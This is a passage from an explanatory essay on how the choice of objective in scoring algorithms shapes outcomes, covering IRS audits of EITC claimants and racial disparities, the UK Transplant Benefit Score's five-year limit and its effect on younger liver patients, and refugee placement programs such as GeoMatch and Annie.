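The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The researchers calculated the same product for non-Black taxpayers and scaled the two results to add up to 1. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. However, the gap also appeared when they used neighbourhood alone.

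They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method split each taxpayer between the groups, so a person with a 0.8 probability of being Black had a weight of 0.8 in the Black group and 0.2 in the non-Black group. This gave a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second method fitted a straight line to audit rates as the probability of being Black rises from 0 to 1, and gave a gap of 1.34 points.

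The true gap, D, lies between these figures under two conditions. Let Y be 1 if the IRS audited a taxpayer and 0 if not, B be 1 if the taxpayer is Black and 0 if not, and b be the estimated probability. With a large enough sample:

first estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

second estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first estimate is too low if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black are audited more often. The second is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are audited more often. To check, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants.

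The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants more than other people. Some 70% or more arose because the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants. *IRS scrambles to reverse dire statistics on plunging audits for millionaires* (Hussein, 2024) reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and were the subject of 43% of EITC audits. The gap in audit rates was almost entirely in letter audits, as rates of in-person audits were roughly the same for both groups.

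### Changing only the target variable

To test whether Black claimants were audited more because they owed more, Elzayn and colleagues grouped claimants by how much tax they had underreported. Black claimants had a higher audit rate at every level, so something in the selection itself had to be responsible.

Ordinary audits cover only people the IRS already suspected, so they are a poor guide to what another selection rule would have found. But the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers each year and checks their returns almost line by line. The researchers pooled 71,878 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014 and treated the EITC claimants among them as a small population whose true tax bills they knew.

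They then trained two models on these claimants, using largely the same information that the IRS has when it selects returns. The models differed only in what they were trained to predict. The credit model predicted how much a person had overclaimed in the EITC and two other refundable credits. The total-tax model predicted all underreported tax, including tax on hidden income. In each simulation, the researchers ranked the claimants by the predicted amounts and simulated audits of the top 1.45%, the real audit rate for EITC claimants. They also ranked claimants by the true amounts, to show what a model that made no errors would do.

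| How claimants are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The credit model nearly reproduced the actual racial gap, while the total-tax model reversed it. The two models were of the same kind and selected the same number of audits from the same group of people. These rates use the lower of the two estimates of the gap, and the higher estimate gives the same pattern.

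The IRS keeps its formula confidential, so the researchers had to infer its objective. According to government documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who do not qualify for refundable credits. Audits also followed predicted overclaims much more closely than predicted total underreporting. This evidence is good but less direct than in the care-management case, where researchers could see that the developers had used cost as a proxy for health need.

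Neither target variable accounts for equal treatment. The total-tax model audits other claimants at almost four times the rate of Black claimants, a larger difference than true underreporting would produce. But it tracks unpaid tax more closely than the overclaimed-credit model does, so the remaining difference is easier to justify. An agency that wanted equal audit rates would have to make them a separate requirement.

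### Why the order reverses

Suppose a claimant named Ann receives 5,000 dollars too much in credits because she claims three nephews who lived with her for only five months of the year. Another claimant, Bob, hides most of his business income, which makes him look poor enough for the EITC. He receives 3,000 dollars too much in credits and also avoids 15,000 dollars in tax. A model would rank Ann first by overclaimed credits but Bob first by total underreported tax, which is 18,000 dollars for him and 5,000 for her.

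Overclaimed credits and hidden income differ in size because only credits have a maximum value. Random audits found a wrongly claimed dependant, usually a child, on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of non-Black claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues did not establish why, but they point to lower marriage rates among Black Americans and the rule against claiming an unmarried partner's child. The largest amounts of hidden business income were more common among non-Black claimants, about 0.2% of whom were in the top 1% of business underreporters, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants.

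The returns that the two models selected therefore had little in common:

| | Credit model | Total-tax model |
|---|---|---|
| Average overclaimed credits | $5,144 | $2,174 |
| Average total underreported tax | $5,952 | $10,164 |
| Returns with a wrongly claimed dependant | 33.1% | 3.6% |
| Returns with underreported business income | 31.4% | 83.9% |
| Yearly cost of the audits | $13 million | $134 million |
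| Yearly underreported tax detected | $2.30 billion | $4.11 billion |

The choice of target accounts for only part of the gap. Even if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits, the gap between Black and other claimants would have been 1.08 percentage points, instead of the actual 1.96. Poor data may explain part of the rest. The birth records that the IRS uses to check claims were much more likely to lack the father's identity when the child appeared on a Black taxpayer's return. A father who claims his own child then has no matching record to make his return look less risky. Correcting these records would narrow the gap without changing the objective.

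### What the wider objective costs

An audit of an EITC claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC audits. These claimants file 3% of the returns the credit model selects and 93% of those the total-tax model selects. Switching from the credit model to the total-tax model would therefore raise the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $344.

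With the same number of audits, the IRS would spend $121 million more a year and detect $1.81 billion more in underreported tax, or about $15 for each extra dollar spent. The tax figure is what auditors say people owe, before appeals and failures to pay, and the cost figure leaves out overheads and litigation. When the researchers used the much longer hours that staff spend on random audits, the extra cost rose to $295 million, still far below the extra tax detected.

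But the IRS may not have the extra money or the trained staff. With the credit model's budget of $13 million, it could carry out only about a tenth of the total-tax model's audits. Elzayn and colleagues therefore also tried a version that kept the existing share of audits for larger businesses. It selected more Black claimants than the unrestricted total-tax model did, but fewer than the credit model. The IRS could therefore achieve part of the improvement without moving staff to business audits.

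### When no reply counts as success

The IRS has mainly judged the Dependent Database by its no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any change to the return. A low rate is meant to show that the IRS is selecting returns accurately and leaving honest taxpayers alone. The measure is seriously flawed because an audit counts as a change when the taxpayer does not reply and the IRS withholds the refund. GAO reports that between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits closed for lack of a reply in each year from 2017 to 2022.

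Suppose the IRS audits 100 people in each of two towns, and 60 in each town have made a mistake. In the first town everyone replies, so 40 audits end with no change. In the second town 40 people never reply, perhaps because they have moved or do not read English well. If mistakes are as common among them as among their neighbours, 24 of the 60 who reply have made no mistake. The no-change rate is 40% in the first town and 24% in the second, although mistakes are equally common in both. A manager who wanted a low no-change rate would send more audits to the second town.

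The scoring model could have the same flaw, because the IRS built it from past audits labelled "change" or "no change". IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply to its letters, so the flaw would affect them more. Labels from past investigations cause similar problems in Amsterdam's welfare checks.

IRS officials gave GAO two reasons for thinking that the effect is small. Earlier research had not suggested that many of the people who did not reply were entitled to the credit, and newer research found that missing replies inflated the estimated error rate by a similar amount for Black and other taxpayers. The officials also accepted that some of the people who did not reply were probably eligible. GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate in three ways: for all audits, without those that closed for lack of a reply, and without those that closed for lack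 of either a reply or sufficient evidence. These calculations would take little work and would show how much of the system's apparent accuracy comes from missing replies.

### Whether tax is owed, or how much

Even when measured correctly, the no-change rate counts an error of 250 dollars the same as one of 25,000. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used the same programme of random audits to study how this affects audits of taxpayers at all incomes. They trained some models to predict whether a person had underreported more than 200 dollars of tax, and others to predict the amount. They used each model to select 0.644% of taxpayers, about 1.1 million a year.

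| Method | Target variable | Tax detected | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, similar to older IRS methods | Whether tax is owed | $6.07 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest, a more flexible method | Whether tax is owed | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Random forest | How much is owed | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

The flexible method was much better than the older one at predicting whether somebody owed tax, but it detected half as much money. Small errors on low and middle incomes were the easiest for it to predict, and it selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. Predicting how much people owed, instead of whether they owed anything, more than tripled the tax detected and moved audits towards richer people, who underreport the most.

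The researchers also tried to correct the "whether" model with constraints. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced detected tax by only $50 million, but the total remained about $3 billion. A standard fairness constraint, which gives people who underreport the same chance of an audit at every income, reduced it to $0.69 billion. Changing the target did far more for both revenue and fairness between incomes than constraining the "whether" model.

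However, about 262,000 audits a year would find no significant underpayment under the "how much" model, compared with 39,000 under the flexible "whether" model. These audits would take up taxpayers' time and worry them needlessly. The no-change rate therefore measures something the IRS ought to care about, and a formula based only on revenue would leave it out.

### The case for pursuing credits

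The strongest practical reason for the IRS's approach is the cost of an audit. The credit model detects roughly 180 dollars for each dollar spent, compared with about 30 for the total-tax model. The total-tax model is better for an agency that can conduct a fixed number of audits, but an agency with a small, fixed budget may do better with cheap audits by letter.

Black and colleagues found the same effect across all incomes. When they set a budget of $125 million and ranked taxpayers by predicted return per dollar of audit cost, every model selected almost exclusively people with low incomes. This was true even of the model that predicted how much people owed, so including cost in the ranking undid the benefit of predicting that amount. Audits in the top tenth of incomes could cost 41 times as much as the cheapest ones.

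These are only the IRS's costs. An EITC letter audit that takes 23 dollars of staff time may cost the taxpayer hundreds. These audits are cheap for the IRS partly because it chose to conduct them by letter and to treat a failure to reply as an admission. Elzayn and colleagues note that audits in which the taxpayer doesn't reply are the cheapest.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, the IRS says that limited resources pushed it towards simple letter audits of EITC claimants. Between the 2010 and 2019 tax years, audit rates fell by 66% for people earning over $5 million and by 57% for those earning under $25,000. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) adds that the IRS lost senior staff, who handled complex audits, faster than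 it lost EITC examiners.

The other argument concerns public money. The federal government lists the EITC among its high-priority programmes for improper payments, and the IRS must submit a plan each year for reducing them. Checking a claim before paying it is easier than recovering the money later. The political pressure goes back to 1997, when House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve funding for the credit in return for stricter enforcement. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity concluded that pressure from Congress, GAO and the Treasury's inspector general to reduce overpayments had influenced how officials set the audit algorithms; two of those three bodies later criticised the results.

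This explains why the IRS audits many EITC claimants, but it is a weaker argument for ranking them by overclaimed credits alone. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize these overclaims over other underpayment. The IRS's own definition of fairness, which GAO quotes, calls for selecting returns by the likelihood of errors "across all areas of potential noncompliance". A score based only on credits does not meet that definition, whether or not it produces racial disparities.

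### What the IRS changed

In 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, acknowledged the racial gap and promised fewer letter audits of people claiming refundable credits. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (May 2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), shows that the division responsible for most of these audits began 86,521 EITC audits in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. Its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so its total hardly changed.

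Halving the number of audits spares many Black claimants an audit but does not by itself make selection more equal. If the audit rate fell from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for other claimants, the ratio between the two rates would stay the same. The changes to selection therefore matter more in the long run.

The IRS replaced the Dependent Database's scoring model in 2024 and worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing information about parents. The gaps for mothers shrank considerably, but many fathers were still missing from the records, Black and Hispanic fathers more often than White fathers. In its pilot, the new model had a lower no-change rate than the old one and selected largely different returns. GAO warned that it also selected a high share of people who did not reply or sent too little evidence, so the improvement may come partly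 from the flaw in the measure.

The IRS also planned two trials of machine-learning models. In one, a model would replace the existing rules for finding people who do not qualify for credits, which might reduce errors but would keep the same objective. In the other, which began in August 2024, a model selects EITC claimants and others with refundable credits for letter audits of their business expenses. This trial directly tests the finding by Elzayn and colleagues, and using letters could make business audits cheaper. However, it covers only expenses, and letters are less suited to finding hidden business income.

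TIGTA mainly criticised the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. IRS officials replied that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risks, whatever their race, and that the agency would compare future results with the gaps already reported. TIGTA found it unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race among all claimants. One way is to combine random audits with estimates of claimants' race, as the original study did. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year, but considered it too early to publish results for the new scoring model.

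In July 2026 GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open, including those on the three versions of the no-change rate and on checking the reliability of the family databases. In its most recent responses on the list, from January 2025, the IRS promised the new no-change rates by June 2025, an analysis of demographic differences by September 2025 and, by January 2026, guidance on using research about fairness to plan audits.

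## Donor livers in the United Kingdom: counting life-years only up to five

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation in the United Kingdom, ranks most adults waiting for a donor liver by a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a particular liver than without a transplant. Extra life reflects what a transplant service values much more closely than overclaimed credits reflect what a tax agency values. But the score counts only the next five years. Largely because of this limit, a typical patient over 60 scores almost twice as high as a patient under 50 whose blood tests show equally severe disease.

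### Need, utility and benefit

Before 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant usually offered a liver to the transplant centre for the donor's area, and the centre chose a patient by need. Since 20 March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has offered livers to named patients across all seven UK centres. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

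The British Liver Trust, a charity, says the designers considered three goals. Ranking by need puts the sickest people first, as most national schemes do. Ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit favours those who would gain the most time, which takes account of both need and utility. To choose between these goals, statisticians simulated what would have happened to past patients under different rules. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking by benefit performed best on deaths on the list and total years of life.

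The score applies only to livers from donors who died after a brain injury, and even then patients in immediate danger come first. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, the nearest centre receives the offer and its doctors choose the patient. These livers accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants since the scheme began, or about a quarter, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* from October 2025.

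### How the score works

The score combines two statistical models, described in detail in NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). One predicts a patient's survival after a transplant from a given donor. The other predicts survival on the waiting list, and counts a patient who becomes too ill to stay on the list as having died.

Let P₁(t) be the predicted probability that the patient is alive with a working transplant after t years. Let P₀(t) be the predicted probability that, without a transplant, the patient has neither died nor become too ill after t years. The score is the difference between the areas under the two curves:

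TBS = ∫₀⁵ P₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ P₀(t) dt

Each area is the average time that patients like this one would survive within the next five years, so neither can exceed five years, or about 1,826 days. A person who would live 40 years after a transplant therefore gets the same first term as one who would live exactly five. Public explanations often describe the score as a difference in the chance of being alive after five years, but researchers report it in days, which fits the calculation above.

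### What the limit does to younger patients

The clearest evidence on age comes from Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*. They used the records of people with chronic liver disease assessed by the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined these patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data and calculated what the score would predict. The results show how the formula ranks people, but not who received livers.

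The two age groups they compared were equally ill by the usual measure, the UK End-Stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), which doctors calculate from blood tests. The median was 56 in both groups, and two scores used in other countries also showed no difference. The Transplant Benefit Score treated the groups very differently:

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
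| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Survival without a transplant, up to five years | 263 | 861 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

With a transplant, predicted survival in both groups is close to the ceiling of 1,826 days and differs by only 26 days. Without one, it differs by 598 days, so about 96% of the gap between the groups comes from predicted survival without a transplant. The ceiling matters because most patients reach it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* (2025) gives a five-year survival rate of 83% for adults after a planned first transplant.

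Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures need. This is strange because the scheme was meant to rank patients by benefit instead of need, so that survival after transplant would be taken into account. The score does not count years after the fifth, and because patients compete for the same livers, a small gain within the first five years will outweigh any number of later years.

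Attia and colleagues also found that some older patients could score high enough to receive an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum severity for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. The American and Eurotransplant schemes did not rank patients by age. In 2023 agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients in the UK waited an average of 156 days longer for a transplant than patients over 60.

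A longer limit would narrow the gap, though it might not put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who did and did not receive transplants over a longer period. The average gain was 6.43 years for people aged 30 to 49 and 6.30 years for those aged 50 to 69, so the older group's two-to-one advantage disappears. But people aged 18 to 29 gained only 4.93 years, because many of them survived a long time without a transplant. This method also stops counting at a fixed point, and recipients may have differed from non-recipients in other ways. A large advantage for the young might appear only in a count of whole lifetimes, which would require decades of records.

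### Predicting survival without a transplant

The prediction that largely decides the ranking is also the harder one to make because, as in the child-welfare example, past decisions affected the recorded outcomes. Before the scheme, centres generally gave livers to the patients in greatest need, so people tended to leave the waiting-list records just as their risk of dying became high. Counting them only as survivors up to that date would make waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list, but the correction works only if the records include the factors that led doctors to choose one patient over another.

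Few patients wait longer than two years, so there is little evidence about the last three of the five years the score covers. NHS Blood and Transplant therefore proposed updating the models with a survival curve estimated from other registries and clinical knowledge. This gap matters most for young patients. Even certain survival through the first two years would account for only about 730 of the 861 days in the table, and the rest must come from the later years, for which there are few records. Attia and colleagues give short follow-up and biased waiting-list data as reasons to doubt the predictions.

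The algorithm failed more plainly on liver cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added a tumour to each. A small tumour roughly doubled predicted survival without a transplant, and a large one increased it by about half, so patients with cancer appeared to need a liver less. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients on the list rarely received a liver through the score, and they were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

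The statisticians had trained separate models for patients without cancer (3,859 registrations) and patients with it (660). The patients with cancer had joined the list with healthier livers. Their median bilirubin, which rises as the liver fails, was 21, compared with 57 in the other group. The data therefore included few people with both a tumour and a badly failing liver.

The choice of baseline year was another likely cause. The models scored new patients without cancer as if they had joined the list in 2006, and new patients with cancer as if they had joined in 2009. By the models' estimates, 2006 was the year of highest risk for patients without cancer. For patients with cancer, the risk in 2009 was about half that in 2010 and two-fifths of that in 2011, although these estimates were very uncertain. The baselines would therefore have tended to overstate the risk for patients without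 cancer and understate it for those with cancer.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues replied to the criticism in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). They argued, according to a reader's comment below the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This might justify a lower priority for some of them, but it does not explain why adding a tumour to the same liver disease should lengthen a person's life without a transplant.

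NHS Blood and Transplant replaced the estimates on 4 October 2022. The methods paper had proposed using records up to 2016, making 2013 to 2016 the baseline, and keeping only factors that were statistically significant. But one significant factor was implausible, because being in hospital appeared to reduce the risk of dying on the list by 45% among patients without cancer. Perhaps many hospital patients received a liver before they could die, so their risk looked lower than it was. Narayanan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been sending such patients to intensive care. After its monitoring committee discussed the problem, NHS Blood and Transplant set the hospital factor to zero on 23 May 2023.

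Both changes were attempts to improve the predictions, and neither removed the five-year limit.

### Fewer early deaths

Allen and colleagues, some of whom work for NHS Blood and Transplant, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. Survival from the date of listing improved, and survival after transplant did not get worse. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that UK policy is to judge an offering scheme by survival from the date of listing. This is sensible, because a scheme judged only by survival after transplant could improve its results by refusing the sickest patients.

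Attia and colleagues acknowledge that death rates on the waiting list also became equal across age groups as livers moved from younger to older patients. If the service aims to protect people of every age equally from dying while they wait, this is a success, and it came from the same shift towards older patients that critics object to. The score may not be the only cause, because the scheme also replaced regional offers with national ones, which by itself could have brought livers to very ill patients in areas with few donors.

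The longer record is less clear, with some years much better than those before the scheme and at least one slightly worse than any of them. NHS Blood and Transplant reports the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Within two years, it was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. The pandemic complicates the comparison, because NHS Blood and Transplant suspended offers based on the score from March to July 2020.

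The ninety-month review found no significant change in survival 90 days or one year after a transplant. This is reassuring, because shifting livers towards patients in greater danger could have lowered survival. But survival at one year is little evidence of whether the scheme has gained more years of life, its first aim.

### When correct predictions still disagree

Better data could correct the cancer and hospital errors, because everyone would agree that the old predictions were wrong, but it would not settle the question of age. Suppose there is one liver for two patients, and the predictions for both are exactly right. Joan is 65 and would live for 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 with one. Mark is 30 and would live for 2.4 years without a transplant and 35 with one.

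| Ranking rule | Joan | Mark | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency: years left without a transplant | 0.7 | 2.4 | Joan |
| Extra years within the next five | 4.3 | 2.6 | Joan |
| Extra years in total | 11.3 | 32.6 | Mark |
| Fair share of life: age at death without a transplant | 65.7 | 32.4 | Mark |

The last rule gives priority to the people who would die youngest without a transplant. It would favour Mark even if he and Joan would gain the same number of years. Better models cannot settle which rule to use, because the rules reflect different views of what allocating livers should achieve.

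There is a good argument for choosing Joan even if the aim is to gain the most years in total, because Mark can probably wait for another liver and Joan cannot. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant, but under the scheme between 59% and 74% of adults, depending on the year, received one within a year of joining the list. If Mark is likely to be among them, giving Joan the first liver may save both lives. The argument fails if patients like Joan keep joining the list and moving ahead of him until he is too ill for surgery.

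Waiting also harms patients in ways the score leaves out. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, includes the account of a person who waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Another patient, who was 27 at transplant, had made plans to end their own life. The organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to include quality of life in its decisions, while accepting that it is hard to compare between diseases.

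The five-year limit falls between a fault of prediction and a choice of value. The designers chose it because five years of data were readily available, not because they had argued that later years should count for less. But the limit still put urgency ahead of total years of life, and it affects patients ranked by the score just as a deliberate choice would.

### Who made the choice, and how patients could contest it

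The Liver Advisory Group produces the allocation policy on behalf of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025). The organisation's medical director and senior management make the final decisions. A group of eight transplant doctors and statisticians began work on updating the score after 2019.

Before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the limit would understate what younger people had to gain. Its 2015 response to the official consultation, which Narayanan and colleagues quote, added that long waits especially harm people who are starting careers and families. The limit stayed, even after the 2022 update. Allen and colleagues' 2024 account briefly discusses the limit but, as Narayanan and colleagues note, does not mention its effect on the young.

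Individual patients had even less influence. Narayanan and colleagues retell a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who learned by accident that the score existed. When she asked health service staff to explain it, they repeatedly told her she would not understand. Her doctors could not override the score, and she could not appeal against it. She finally saw how age affected her chances by using an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built. Doctors can ask a national panel to admit a patient who does not meet the usual criteria for the list, but this does not change the ranking of patients already on it.

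Doctors have more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. In *NLOS*, a statement of September 2025, the charity PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease often diagnosed in early adulthood. The charity wants centres to keep this freedom until a new scheme has proved fair.

### The review of the scheme

In March 2025 the British Liver Trust invited patients to take part in a formal review of the scheme, including its goals. In September PSC Support responded to a draft of the review committee's report and described its main recommendations. The committee proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. It advised against using age as an unadjusted variable, and recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's priority. Patients with cancer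 and less common conditions would join the main ranking, and certain diagnoses would receive standard extra points.

These proposals would replace the scheme's goal as well as correct its predictions. Ranking patients by need would mean no longer trying to favour those who will live longest after a transplant, although the present score makes little use of that information anyway. Later decades would still not count, so a younger patient would rank level with an older one who was equally ill. Narayanan and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the age gap, such as collecting better data or constraining the age distribution of recipients. They dislike simply removing age from the models, but concede that this may be easier to defend to the public.

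Changing the scheme has been slow. PSC Support cites the draft's finding that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. In November 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were examining the likely impact of the recommendations, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). A month later the medical director announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a liver specialist, had helped write both the 2023 criticism of the cancer predictions and the 2024 study of age. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in 2026, still describes a scheme that ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

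NHS Blood and Transplant has moved faster on hearts. On 2 December 2026 it announced that, from the following week, children would have much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Under the old rules, children came behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. Doctors and families had protested that children were waiting five times as long as adults.

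## Placing refugees where they are most likely to find work

Governments and aid agencies often decide where newly arrived refugees will live, and that first placement affects their chances of work for years. Two computer programs, GeoMatch and Annie, estimate each refugee's chance of finding a job in every available place, then recommend placements that maximise the sum of those chances. In a randomised trial in Switzerland, GeoMatch raised the share of households with somebody in work after three years from about 48% to 53%. The version on trial in the Netherlands has a much cruder objective, which counts a family as a success if one member holds any job during the first year, even for a day.

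### From a person's chances to a family's town

The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed GeoMatch. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) describes its three steps. The first is prediction. For each place, the researchers train a separate model on data about refugees who went there in the past, such as their age, sex, language and country of origin. They then apply every model to each new arrival. Using separate models can show which characteristics help refugees more in some places than in others. In Switzerland, for example, speaking French helps refugees more in a French-speaking canton (one of the country's 26 states) than in a German-speaking one.

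Officials place families together, so the second step combines the members' chances. Let p₁(t), p₂(t) and so on be their predicted chances of work in town t. The 2018 version scores the town by the chance that at least one of them finds a job:

v(t) = 1 − (1 − p₁(t)) × (1 − p₂(t)) × …

This assumes that one person's success does not affect another's, which may be wrong for parents who share the care of small children.

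The third step assigns the families. If tᵢ is the town chosen for family i, and c(t) is the number of families that town t can take, the program solves:

maximise Σ vᵢ(tᵢ), subject to no town t receiving more than c(t) families

The quotas prevent the program from sending everybody to the towns with the most jobs, so to raise employment it has to identify who would benefit most from each place.

Trapp, Teytelboym and colleagues built Annie for HIAS, an American resettlement agency, and describe it in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (2018). They named it after Annie Moore, the first immigrant on record at Ellis Island. Annie works much like GeoMatch, except that in the second step it adds up the family members' chances of finding work, so the total is the expected number of refugees in work.

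The rule for combining adults' chances of finding work can decide where a family lives. Suppose two adults have chances of 0.50 and 0.05 in town A, and 0.30 each in town B.

| How the family's chances are combined | Town A | Town B | Better town |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one finds work (GeoMatch in 2018 and in the Netherlands) | 0.525 | 0.51 | A |
| Sum (Annie) | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Average (GeoMatch in the Swiss trial) | 0.275 | 0.30 | B |
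| Highest chance in the family | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |
| Lowest chance in the family | 0.05 | 0.30 | B |

The first rule selects town A, although town B would produce more jobs on average (0.60 against 0.55). In town A, the second adult's chance of work adds only 0.025 to the family's score, so it has little effect on where the program places the family. If men have found work more often in the past, that adult will usually be a woman.

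The rule is defensible because a household's first wage probably makes more difference than its second. The average also has a weakness, because it gives a couple the same weight as a single person, even though moving the couple could produce two jobs. Trapp and colleagues compared the sum, the average and the highest chance on past data. An assignment that was best under one rule usually came within a few per cent of the best possible score under the others. The choice of rule may therefore matter a great deal to particular families while hardly changing the total.

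### Why some people go to their second-best town

Maximising a total does not give each person the best available place. Suppose two single refugees, Amina and Omar, need homes, and two towns have one place each.

| | Chance of work in Northtown | Chance of work in Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Omar | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Both are more likely to find work in Northtown. If Amina goes there and Omar goes to Southtown, their chances add up to 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. If they swap, the total is 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05. The program therefore sends Amina to Southtown. Her chance in Northtown is higher than Omar's, but she loses less by going elsewhere.

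AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023) wrongly describes the Swiss program as giving each person "the best possible match". But somebody has to go to Southtown under any system with limited places. A lottery would choose that person by chance, and a caseworker who handled files one at a time would favour whoever came first. Sending Amina there produces more jobs on average than either method would, but it gives her a worse chance of finding work for the benefit of a stranger.

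Refugees arrive throughout the year, and officials must place each family before they know who will come next. A placement may therefore take a spot from someone who has not yet arrived. HIAS first used Annie to find the best assignment for each group of arrivals without regard to later ones. The best towns filled up early, partly with people who would have done almost as well elsewhere.

*Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* describes the solution now built into Annie. The program gives each place in a town a price, which estimates how much future employment the agency would lose by using up that place. To set the prices, the program draws many possible sequences of future arrivals from the previous six months' records and works out the best assignment for each. It then subtracts the price from the family's score:

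adjusted score = expected jobs in the family − (family size × price of a place in that town)

If Amina arrives first and the agency expects somebody like Omar, giving her the Northtown place would reduce the expected number of future jobs by 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. Her adjusted score for Northtown is therefore 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. Her score for Southtown stays at 0.50 because nobody else is competing for the place, so she goes there.

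In simulations on six years of HIAS data, this method achieved over 98% of the employment possible with perfect foresight, compared with about 90% for the earlier version. These figures treat the predicted chances as correct, so they measure how well the program manages places rather than how many refugees found jobs. The method also depends on a good forecast of arrivals. In the 2017 fiscal year, only 65% of the approved number arrived after the Trump administration cut admissions. The program would have held back far too many places that year. HIAS staff expected the cuts before the official figures changed, which is a good reason to let staff correct the program's forecasts.

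### Simulated gains and the winner's curse

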